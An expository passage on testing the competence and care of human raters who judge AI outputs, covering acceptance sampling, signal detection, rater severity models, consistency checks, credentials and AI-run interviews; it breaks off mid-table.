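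Real applicants also have accuracies between 70% and 90%. Klie and colleagues handle the equivalent problem with acceptance sampling, which the US military used to check deliveries of equipment. The inspector chooses an error rate that is clearly acceptable, one that is clearly unacceptable, and the risk she will tolerate of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. These determine how many items to inspect and how many errors to allow. Batches with error rates between the two are considered good enough to accept if necessary. A 40-item test that allows up to seven errors is such a plan, with a 4.2% risk of failing an applicant who is 90% accurate and a 5.5% risk of passing one who is 70% accurate.

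This needs up to 50% fewer inspections than an interval with similar guarantees, but it doesn't estimate anyone's accuracy. One version, double sampling, saves more work by stopping early when the result is clear. On a rater test, anyone with at most one mistake in the first 20 items could pass at once, while everyone else would do 20 more and need 33 correct out of 40 overall. Unlike in a retake, the first 20 answers would still count. About 39% of the good raters would finish after 20 items, and the share of poor raters admitted would rise only from 5.5% to 5.8%.

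Licensing bodies usually ask a panel of practitioners how many questions a minimally competent person should get right. A panel could do this for raters too, and its opinion would affect only the pass mark, not the answer key. But panels can misjudge difficulty. The experienced programmers whom McAleese and colleagues hired missed many planted bugs. A pass mark that seems modest might therefore reject nearly everyone, so the developer should try the items on some working raters before the panel sets the mark.

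Kane and Kane also suggest borrowing a method from drug trials, in which researchers plot the dose against the response and look for the range where more of the drug stops helping. A developer with enough checked work could plot raters' test scores against their later error rates. The plot probably won't show an obvious cutoff, since Kane and Kane think exams usually resemble drugs whose effect rises slowly and steadily. They also warn that moving a pass mark changes the pass rate most for groups whose scores cluster around it. If a developer tests people in their second language, raising the mark slightly could exclude many of them.

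### Catching defects and objecting to everything

A percentage correct combines two things, the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones and the readiness to object. Suppose that Dana, Emil and Farah each judge 50 defective outputs and 50 sound ones:

| Rater | Defective outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40 | 20 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
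| Emil | 45 | 40 | 55% | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Farah | 30 | 10 | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 |

Emil catches the most defects because he flags almost everything, and he is the worst of the three at telling defective outputs from sound ones. A developer who tested only with defective outputs would hire him first.

Signal detection theory separates ability from readiness. It assumes that each output gives the rater some impression of how faulty it is. Impressions of sound outputs follow a bell curve, and impressions of defective outputs follow another bell curve of the same width, further along. The rater flags an output when her impression passes a threshold. The sensitivity $d'$ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, and the criterion $c$ is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives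 the usual estimates:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the share of defective outputs the rater flags, $F$ is the share of sound ones she flags, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For Dana, $H$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.4, so $d'=0.842-(-0.253)\approx1.10$. A $d'$ of 0 means that a rater flags sound and defective outputs at the same rate. A negative $c$ means that she tends to flag outputs, and a positive $c$ means that she tends to pass them.

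Dana and Farah distinguish sound outputs from defective ones equally well and differ only in their thresholds, which a developer may be able to move by changing the instructions. If Emil moved his threshold to the midpoint, he would still be right only 59% of the time on a test with equal numbers of sound and defective outputs, while Dana would be right 71% of the time.

The best threshold depends on the work. If 100 of 1,000 ordinary outputs are defective, Dana catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 360 sound ones, Farah catches 60 and wrongly flags 180, and Emil catches 90 and wrongly flags 720. Dana is a better choice than Farah if a missed defect is a security hole, but Farah may be better if someone has to investigate every flag.

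AI systems that judge images are an example of this. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96.2% of AI-generated portraits, while people identified 84.7%. But Opus 4.8 recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs as real, compared with 85.7% for people. Those rates imply a $d'$ of about 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for people. Some newer models discriminated better than young adults.

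The same statistics can show what training changed. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the trainers showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught them to answer "AI" more often. The analysts' $d'$ rose by 0.36. Their criterion moved towards "AI" by 0.12, but a shift of that size could easily be chance. So most of the improvement probably came from telling the images apart better.

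When raters choose between two answers, the criterion measures their preference for one side. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses it this way in a study of people and models picking out human writing. A rater who leans left will score well if the better answer is usually on the left, so the developer should put it on each side equally often. A $d'$ from pairs isn't directly comparable with one from single outputs, because seeing both answers at once gives the rater more information. The standard theory allows for this by dividing $z(H)-z(F)$ by $\sqrt2$.

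A rater who flags every defective output has an $H$ of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. With this correction, a perfect score gives a $d'$ of 3.96 on a test with 20 defective and 20 sound outputs, and 4.67 on a test with 50 of each. Scores near the top therefore depend partly on the test's length.

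$d'$ also has a wide margin of error. Dana's 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.6 and Emil's is −0.2 to 1.1. The intervals overlap, so even a 100-item test doesn't firmly establish that she discriminates better than he does.

### Severe and lenient raters

Raters who score on a scale can also differ in harshness. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a method from educational testing, where examiners have long marked the same essay differently. It describes severe and lenient raters, who give lower or higher marks than their colleagues whatever the quality of the output. It also describes raters with "centrality", who keep to the middle of the scale and so hide real differences between outputs.

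Their many-facet Rasch model estimates these habits and the quality of the outputs together:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ the score $k$ rather than $k-1$ on question $i$, such as coherence. Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to do well on that question, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ is her threshold for that score. If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary 5 or 6, a rater whose severity is one unit higher chooses 6 over 5 about 27% of the time.

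They applied the model to data from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, in which 15 raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four questions. Three raters tended to be lenient and three severe, and one of the severe ones, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. T5, an older model trained without human feedback, had the highest average raw score of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback scored higher than T5.

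A developer could therefore pick the wrong system because harsh raters happened to score the better one. I wouldn't put much weight on this ranking, though. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, many summaries had only one rater, and some estimates rest on few ratings. They also fitted the model separately for each system, because they could not estimate a version that included them all, so it is unclear how far the scores share a common scale.

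The method requires raters to score some of the same outputs. If one group scores only the morning's outputs and another only the afternoon's, nobody can tell whether lower scores in the morning reflect harsher raters or worse outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough shared outputs to link all the raters.

A bigger limitation for testing competence is that the model measures severity against the other raters, so the only rater who notices a false claim looks severe. Having her score outputs of known quality can settle whether she is. She is probably right if she marks down only the faulty outputs, and harsh if she marks down the sound ones just as much. The suggested rule of flagging the most extreme 2.5% of raters at each end also compares raters with each other, so it will always flag somebody in a large pool, however good the pool is.

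Uniform severity doesn't affect a rater's comparison of two answers, because she takes the same amount off both. If she scores outputs on a scale, her severity can be corrected afterwards, as long as she ranks the outputs correctly. This correction doesn't help when a rater scores a false answer above a true one.

### Measuring care with an expert

When items have no answer key, the usual way to check raters is to have an expert relabel some of the items. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether model judges favour their own answers, compared its raters with a more experienced team on 210 items. The raters' average accuracy against that team's labels was 91%, and the study concluded that the raters understood the guidelines as well as the experienced team did. This figure measures agreement with experts, so an error that both teams make counts as correct.

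*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many items such a check needs. In its model, a rater judges each pair of answers carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks one at random. When careful, she prefers the first answer with probability $p$, the share of the whole population that would prefer it. The expert prefers it with probability $p_e$.

If the rater flips a coin, she agrees with the expert half the time. If she is careful, they agree with probability

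$$p\,p_e+(1-p)(1-p_e)=\frac{1+c}{2},\qquad c=4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right).$$

This $c$ has nothing to do with the criterion in signal detection. It is 1 when everybody, including the expert, would choose the same answer, and 0 when either is evenly split. Averaging over careful and careless verdicts, and writing $\bar c$ for the average of $c$ over the items, gives an agreement rate of

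$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}.$$

With clear-cut items, a rater with $\eta=0.8$ agrees with the expert 90% of the time and one with $\eta=0.95$ agrees 97.5% of the time. With less obvious items the two rates move together, and it takes many more items to tell the raters apart. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a rater with $\eta=0.8$ and an 80% chance of passing one with $\eta=0.95$. Using the standard normal approximation, the test needs about this many items:

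| $\bar c$ | Agreement at $\eta=0.8$ | Agreement at $\eta=0.95$ | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97.5% | 70 |
| 0.64 | 75.6% | 80.4% | 470 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 73.8% | 900 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 61.9% | 4,200 |

The second row shows the result when the rater and the expert each have a 90% chance of preferring the better answer on every item. A task with those odds doesn't sound ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to any method of inspection, even one that knows the true preference probabilities. Add the chance of passing a careless rater to the chance of failing a careful one. With $n$ inspected items, the total is at least

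$$\tfrac12\exp\!\big(-n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the labels of the two raters look on an average item. On three public datasets (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra), it takes 100 to 500 inspected items to bring this total down to a reasonable level. Many of the pairs in those datasets are close calls. In one, both answers to "What is the history of the bed?" run from simple platforms in ancient times to adjustable beds, and it is hard to say which is better. A fourth dataset, Skywork, has mostly clear preferences and needs far fewer items.

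These figures are optimistic, since real experts don't know the true probabilities. For some datasets the probabilities came from a preference model, which Liu and colleagues treat as better than a human expert for this purpose. That is a strange assumption in a paper about checking humans, but it affects only the estimate of how many items to inspect, not whether any rater passes.

If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the developer would have to pay an expert to inspect a few hundred of each rater's pairs every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that much money could hire the experts to do the labelling instead. It would then face the problem of "how to assess the expert". For items with a checkable answer, the company can give the expert the same kind of test as everyone else and score it against independent facts.

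The developer also needs to know $\bar c$ to infer $\eta$ from the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 70% could come from a rater with $\eta=0.8$ on items with $\bar c=0.5$, or from a rater with $\eta=0.4$ on clear-cut items.

### Measuring care by repeating items

Because of the cost, Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring. The developer shows the rater some items twice and counts how often she gives the same verdict. In their model, a rater who isn't paying attention repeats herself half the time. A careful one repeats herself with probability $1-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ allows for honest changes of mind. The expected consistency is therefore

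$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

This has the same form as the agreement rate, with $1-\delta$ in place of $\bar c$, so repeating items works better than using an expert whenever $1-\delta$ is larger than $\bar c$. With $\delta=0.02$, the value in the paper's main economic experiments, separating $\eta=0.8$ from $\eta=0.95$ takes about 80 repeated items, however ambiguous the items are. With $\delta=0.2$, it takes about 230. Repeating items also requires no expert and doesn't penalise people with unusual tastes.

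The calculation assumes that the developer knows $\delta$ and that it is about the same for every rater. Suppose a rater has $\eta=0.95$ but changes her mind more than expected, with $\delta=0.2$. She will be consistent 88% of the time, and a developer who assumes $\delta=0.02$ will estimate her $\eta$ at 0.78 and wrongly conclude that she is careless. The calculation also assumes that a rater is careful either both times she rates an item or neither time. If her attention instead varies independently between the two ratings, a rater with $\eta=0.8$ who never changes her mind will be consistent on 82% of items, while the formula predicts 90%.

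A careless rater may also answer consistently instead of at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, is perfectly consistent. So is one who always picks the left answer, unless the developer swaps the sides the second time. A rater who recognises a repeated item can copy her earlier verdict. Liu and colleagues simulated the consistency checks, so their results don't show how often real raters do any of these things.

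They also consider how to pay raters based on such checks. In their model, when the number of inspected items $n$ is large, pay that rises steadily with the score serves the developer better than an all-or-nothing bonus. The developer's loss from being unable to observe raters' care directly shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when pay rises steadily with the score, and to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with a bonus. These results assume that raters dislike risk and that the developer knows how they weigh money against effort.

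Even if all the assumptions hold, $\eta$ measures care rather than competence, so an ignorant but consistent rater passes. Someone who approves the faulty leap-year function every time she sees it gets an estimated $\eta$ close to 1. Liu and colleagues list lack of expertise among the causes of bad labels, but their model doesn't represent it separately. In the model, a careful rater always judges as the population does, so she shares any false belief the population holds.

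### Separating care from knowledge

Known-answer items can separate the two if some are obvious and others require expertise. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has a good example of an obvious item. The prompt in one of its attention tests asks for an essay for a school science project, and only one response is an essay. The others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A wrong choice is a sign of carelessness, as with the misplaced answers that Hosking and colleagues used.

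Now suppose a rater who is paying attention knows the answer to a share $k$ of the specialist items and guesses on the rest. With two possible verdicts, her expected accuracy is $\frac{1+\eta}{2}$ on the obvious items and $\frac{1+\eta k}{2}$ on the specialist ones. If she gets 38 out of 40 obvious items right, $\eta$ is about 0.9. If she gets 32 out of 40 specialist items right, $\eta k$ is about 0.6, so $k$ is about two thirds. The specialist score alone would also fit an expert who paid attention 60% of the time.

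The estimate is rough, because even if $\eta$ were exactly 0.9, the interval for 32 out of 40 would allow $k$ to be anything from about a third to nearly nine tenths. The estimate also assumes that she takes equal care over both kinds of item and guesses when she doesn't know. A rater with a false belief does worse than guessing on the items it affects, and her errors there will all be in the same direction. The developer should therefore look at which specialist items she missed as well as how many.

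## What credentials, interviews and reputation show

A good known-answer test takes time to build, so developers often rely on reputation, qualifications, training or interviews instead. Any of these could replace the test if it predicted how accurately people judge. To find out whether one does, researchers have to ask people questions whose answers have been established independently, then compare their scores with that sign of competence.

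### Reputation

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) measured reputation in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants came from medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and related fields, and ranged from relative novices to people with up to 50 years' experience. After brief introductions, each participant privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average score that the others gave them.

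The participants then estimated five to ten quantities from their own field. The researchers took the true values from sources such as regulatory databases and unpublished experimental results, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's standing. Participants first answered privately, then most of the groups discussed their differences, and everyone answered again.

Burgman and colleagues correlated status with the size of people's errors. The table reverses the sign, so a positive number means that people with higher status were more accurate:

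| Workshop | People | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the groups were small. Pooling the first answers, with more weight on larger groups, gives a correlation of about 0.19, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.37. So status probably has some value, but very little. At that correlation, if scores are roughly bell-shaped, the higher-status person in a random pair would be more accurate about 56% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because luck strongly affects scores based on so few questions.

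Every group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but the others' opinions didn't reveal who it was. Burgman and colleagues conclude that "the only way to identify them is to test participants".

Self-assessments of expertise would have been no more helpful. They correlated with peer assessments at 0.85 across the workshops, and the two matched closely even where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Participants seem to have judged themselves and each other by the same few credentials. OpenAI's screen for the InstructGPT raters also asked them to assess their own expertise.

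### Titles and experience

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared people by title and background. Its 76 participants answered questions about natural resource management before discussing them. The 41 people with the title of doctor or professor were not clearly more accurate than the rest. Age, type of employer and previous experience giving expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef made no clear difference either. There was some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. Some groups were very small, so the study could easily have missed modest differences.

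Almost everyone in these studies had some relevant background. Titles may be more useful for telling specialists from the general public. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts usually estimated facts in their own area better than laypeople did. But that area can be narrow, and Huang and colleagues found that their annotators did worse on a neighbouring topic.

Experience improves judgment most when people find out quickly whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, whose predictions are confirmed or refuted within days. A rater who never learns which of her verdicts were wrong could do the job for years without improving.

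Some qualifications rest on a test with an answer key. A medical licence, for example, is evidence that a doctor once knew what her examinations covered. But a developer needs to know whether the doctor would notice a wrong dose in a fluent answer written by an AI system, and those examinations are unlikely to have tested that.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation allows a direct comparison between qualified and unqualified raters. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the human judgments in a major 2019 translation competition, and that fewer than half of those judgments came from workers who had passed quality control. It also cites earlier research in which crowd workers accepted subtle errors more readily than professional translators did.

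Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-rated translations from the 2020 competition, with ten versions of each text. People had written three of the English-to-German versions and two of the Chinese-to-English versions, and machines had produced the rest. Crowd workers scored the translations from 0 to 6, as did six professional translators per language pair. Six other professionals per pair marked individual errors, with a major error usually counting five times as much as a minor one.

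The professionals' qualifications mattered much more for Chinese to English than for English to German. Ten versions form 45 pairs, and for English to German, the crowd workers and the professionals using the same scale put 42 of them in the same order. For Chinese to English, they agreed on only 27 of 44 (the professionals scored one pair equally). There, the professionals ranked the two human versions first and second, while the crowd workers ranked a machine version first and one of the human versions seventh. Some of this gap may be noise, because each sentence had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

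Freitag and colleagues use the professionals' error marks as a "platinum standard", so this comparison measures how well everyone else agrees with professionals and doesn't establish which group judged better. The two groups of professionals were different people, but they could still share preferences from their training.

The only independent fact is who or what wrote each version. Both groups of professionals ranked every human version above every machine version, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. They could evidently tell the two apart, but they would have produced the same ranking if they just shared a preference for the way translators write.

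One of the human English-to-German translations was a deliberately loose paraphrase. In the competition's own evaluation, a mix of researchers and translators ranked it last of the ten. The crowd workers ranked it fifth and the professionals third. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. That is plausible, but the original evaluation ranked the paraphrase last even though some of its raters were translators.

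The marked errors could provide a better test. If a professional marks a missing clause or a wrong number, anyone who reads both languages can check it against the source, and a developer could use the confirmed errors to score both groups.

Professionals also differ in how harshly they score. For Chinese-to-English translation, the harshest of the six gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they scored similar amounts of output from each system.

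### Training

Completing a course doesn't guarantee any improvement. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked seven computer science graduate students to read a harmful request and an AI model's written reasoning about it. The students then predicted whether the model's final answer would be safe, which usually meant a refusal, or unsafe. One group had 100 examples with the outcomes to learn from, and the other had only instructions and an overview. On 60 test items, they averaged:

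| | With the examples | Without the examples |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for safe answers | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| Agreement within the group (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The untrained students were slightly more accurate, by about one item in 60, but with three or four people in each group, this isn't evidence that training does harm. The examples didn't visibly help, either. One student spent over an hour on them without finding a strategy, and another didn't go back to them because the task seemed intuitive. Based on interviews, Chan and colleagues suspected that some students had learned to rely on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

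The accuracy figures also overstate both groups' skill. Up to 75% of the examples in the study's data were unsafe, so if the test items had a similar mix, someone who always answered "unsafe" would have scored about 75%.

The answer key came from automated judges, which Chan and colleagues chose because their verdicts reportedly correlated strongly with people's. The key therefore still relies on agreement between people and automated judges, but this probably does little harm here, because anyone can read a model's answer and usually tell whether it refused or gave instructions.

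Training can work, as it seems to have for the intelligence analysts who learned to spot AI-generated images. To find out whether a particular course works, a developer can randomly assign half of the new raters to take it first, then test everyone on known-answer items the course didn't cover.

### Current recruitment

Mercor, a company that supplies expert raters to AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The news site Bianet reports that applicants to Mercor and similar firms first take a video assessment run by an AI avatar. The software assesses the technical depth of their answers as well as their speech, including filler words, speed and pacing. Some applicants also meet a person. Hackajob's job advertisement *EPM Recruiter* (2026) seeks interviewers to vet shortlisted experts in law, finance, healthcare and engineering for Mercor, in structured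 conversations of about 20 minutes.

Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to Bianet. A low acceptance rate shows that many people applied for each place, but not that those accepted are competent, since a lottery could have the same rate. Still, strict selection can help even when interview scores predict accuracy only weakly. Suppose their correlation with accuracy is 0.19, the same as for status in the workshops, and applicants average 75% accuracy with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The top 2% by interview score would average about 79%, but about a third of them would be less accurate than the average applicant.

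Credentials also don't help if the developer ignores them when assigning work. In late 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini model. Earlier guidelines had told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, but Google then allegedly told them not to skip any. A more recent article, SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, summarises interviews in The Guardian with raters who had to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge.

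In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A trade union helped run the survey, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the figure may not hold for the whole industry. But these reports give a developer good reason to check whether each rater has shown she can do the tasks she is given.

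### When an AI interviewer brings back the circle

When a model decides whether a candidate's answers to an AI interviewer are right, the selection is circular, because the firm is choosing raters for their agreement with a model before any rating begins. Suppose the model's answer for the number of US presidential electors is 270, which is wrong. A candidate who says 538 loses marks, and if she is rejected as a result, she never takes a test that could show she was right.

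Agreement with a model can also influence hiring indirectly. A firm might train its automated interviewer on records of past raters the firm considered successful because they agreed with a reward model. The interviewer would then learn to favor candidates who resemble those raters, even if it never marks an answer itself.

If the model only asks questions and records the replies, and someone marks these against independent facts, the interview is a spoken known-answer test. Scoring speech patterns also avoids relying on agreement with the model, but these patterns have little to do with competence, since a rater working in her second language may pause often and still spot a wrong dose.

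In *Better Together* (2025), candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw an AI interview report were more likely to pass a final interview with a hiring manager. The pass rate rose from 37.9% to about 58% in one comparison and from 28.6% to about 46% in another. The final interview was blind, so the hiring manager wasn't deferring to the report. This is decent evidence that an AI interview predicts success in a human interview. It doesn't show that either interview predicts how accurately someone will rate AI outputs, since both might reward people who speak well.

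To validate an interview for raters, a firm has to give the known-answer test to some of the applicants who failed the interview as well as to some who passed. If it tests only the people it hired, it can't tell whether those it rejected would have done just as well. It should also look separately at the items that the interviewer's model gets wrong. Here is an invented result for a 40-item test on which the model itself is right 32 times:

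| | Correct where the model is right | Correct where the model is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the interview | 90% | 35% | 79% |
| Failed the interview | 80% | 60% | 76% |

The interview has turned away the people who were best at catching the model's mistakes, even though it seems to work a little when judged by the overall scores. A firm that saw this pattern should stop letting the model mark answers.

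### Two published accounts of expert raters

OpenAI released two benchmarks in 2025 that depend heavily on professionals' judgments. One of them, HealthBench, tests how AI systems handle 5,000 conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and that physicians wrote the criteria for marking the answers.

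*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, on tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Other experts from each occupation helped grade the work, usually without being told who or what had produced it.

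| Statement | What it rests on | Does it measure accuracy against independent facts? |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: 262 physicians in 60 countries | Credentials that records can confirm | No |
| HealthBench: criteria written by physicians | Physicians' judgment | No |
| GDPval: at least four years' experience | Employment history that records can confirm | No |
| GDPval: fewer than 10% of applicants selected to write tasks | A count of applications | No |
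| GDPval: passed a video interview | An interviewer's verdict | No |
| GDPval: passed a quiz | The quiz's answer key | Only if the key does |
| GDPval: promoted to reviewer | Researchers' and senior reviewers' opinions of their work | No |
| GDPval: over an hour per comparison | Recorded working time | No, it is evidence of care |
| GDPval: graders agreed 71% of the time | The graders' own verdicts | No |

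An outsider could confirm several of these statements, but they describe the experts' careers or working time, not how well they judge. The quiz could be an exception, depending on where its answers came from. Still, people with 14 years' experience who spend over an hour on a comparison probably notice a great deal that a crowd worker would miss.

The 71% agreement rate is also hard to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. They also found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, which is partly what chance would produce. Graders preferred the work of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it that often for unrelated reasons would still agree on about 78% of comparisons.

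In another check, Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's. In 23% of the new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. Graders also considered style and layout, so an agreement rate can't show whether one of the two graders missed something or they valued different things.

A test of the graders could use work with a planted defect, such as a budget whose total omits a row, but it would be expensive. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of AI-generated work, at an estimated cost of $86, so a 20-item test would take about 36 hours and cost about $1,700 per grader. Using short extracts would be much cheaper, but finding an error in a few rows is easier than finding it in a whole workbook.

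## Testing judgements that have no answer key

A manager asks a chatbot for a reference letter for a former employee. He says she was very good with customers but often late. The chatbot writes two letters that differ mainly in whether they mention her lateness. Careful raters may prefer different letters, because some think a reference should be kind and others think the manager should be fully open with the next employer. This is a contested item, so a developer can't mark either choice wrong.

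Parts of the judgment do have correct answers, so the developer should ask about them separately:

| Question for the rater | How to check her answer |
|---|---|
| Is the letter shorter than 200 words? | Count the words |
| Does it say that she worked there for three years? | Read the letter |
| Does it contradict anything the manager said? | Compare it with his request |
| Is the tone too gushing? | No answer key |
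| Is it fair to leave out her lateness? | No answer key |
| Which letter is more helpful overall? | No answer key |

The developer can test the checkable parts by planting defects, for example by adding the false sentence "She was never late" to one letter. If a rater gives only an overall verdict and prefers that letter, nobody can tell whether the rater missed the false sentence or noticed it but cared more about the tone. Asking about facts and tone separately helps to distinguish the two. It also makes it easier to notice when a rater's dislike of an answer has affected their judgement of its facts, as happened with the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

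A rater's good score on questions with known answers is only weak evidence that they judge other questions well. The developer can still test whether the rater's verdicts on those other questions change when, and only when, they should.

### Changes that should and should not matter

The simplest version of this test shows the rater the same item again, unchanged. The developer can use these repeats to estimate how careful the rater is and to set an upper limit on how accurate the rater can be. If a rater gives a letter 4 out of 10 on Monday and 9 on Thursday, at least one of those scores is badly off, whatever score the letter deserves.

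Wine competitions are a good setting for testing whether judges are consistent, because a judge can't easily recognise a wine she has already tasted. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed four years of results from 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including triplicate samples poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

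These judges were experts, so expert status doesn't guarantee consistency in matters of taste. The 10% figure may understate their consistency, because scores that differ by a single point can fall on either side of a medal boundary. A judge can also look consistent by luck. One who picked at random from no medal, bronze, silver and gold would give all three samples of one wine the same award one time in 16.

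Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If raters of AI outputs are similar, a developer could trust them more to reject poor answers than to rank good ones. The developer could easily check this by having raters score both good and poor answers twice.

Repeated letters are easier to recognise than repeated wines, so the developer may prefer to change a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, usually the order of the two letters. Suppose a rater judges 40 pairs twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and changes her choice on ten of them. If she picked the left-hand letter both times on nine of those ten pairs, she probably favours the left side, because a rater with no such bias would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If she picked the left both times on five pairs and the right both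 times on the other five, she may have been careless, or she may have found those pairs too close to call. The developer can distinguish these two explanations more easily if the rater also records how strong each preference is.

People's judgments of their own values and tastes shift for equally odd reasons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values, and another study in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods.

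A full test combines changes that shouldn't matter with changes that should. For the reference letter, it might include these:

| Change to one letter | Expected effect on its score |
|---|---|
| Move it to the other side of the screen | None |
| Give the employee a different surname | None |
| Add the false sentence "She was never late" | Down |
| Delete the praise for her work with customers | Down |
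| Add a tactful mention of her lateness | Up or down, but in the same direction for similar letters |

For the first four rows, the developer needs to know only which way the score should move, not what score the letter deserves. People with quite different views of references could accept the expected direction. The last row compares the rater's own judgements with each other. If she marks one letter down for hiding lateness from the next employer, she should also mark down a letter that hides a waiter's or an accountant's lateness, unless she can name a difference that matters.

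The developer has to look at the results of both kinds of test together, because a rater who scores every letter 7 will pass all the tests in which the score should stay the same, and a rater who changes the score after any edit will pass many of the tests in which it should change.

### Dividing discrimination by inconsistency

Weiss and Shanteau combined these two requirements into one number, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). The index divides a judge's discrimination (how differently she scores different items) by her inconsistency (how differently she scores the same item on different occasions).

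Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, calculate both quantities with the standard formulas from analysis of variance. If a rater scores each of $k$ items $r$ times, and $x_{ij}$ is her score for item $i$ on occasion $j$, then

$$\mathrm{CWS}=\frac{\dfrac{r}{k-1}\sum_i(\bar x_i-\bar x)^2}{\dfrac{1}{k(r-1)}\sum_i\sum_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)^2}$$

where $\bar x_i$ is her average score for item $i$ and $\bar x$ is her average for all items.

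Here are invented scores from three raters who each judged four reference letters twice, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Letter | Length | Gwen | Hugo | Irene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and warm | 90 words | 8, 9 | 8, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Accurate but stiff | 140 words | 6, 5 | 4, 8 | 6, 6 |
| Falsely says she was never late | 190 words | 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 9, 9 |
| Accurate but slightly gushing | 110 words | 7, 8 | 9, 5 | 4, 5 |
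| **Discrimination** | | 14 | 4 | 13.1 |
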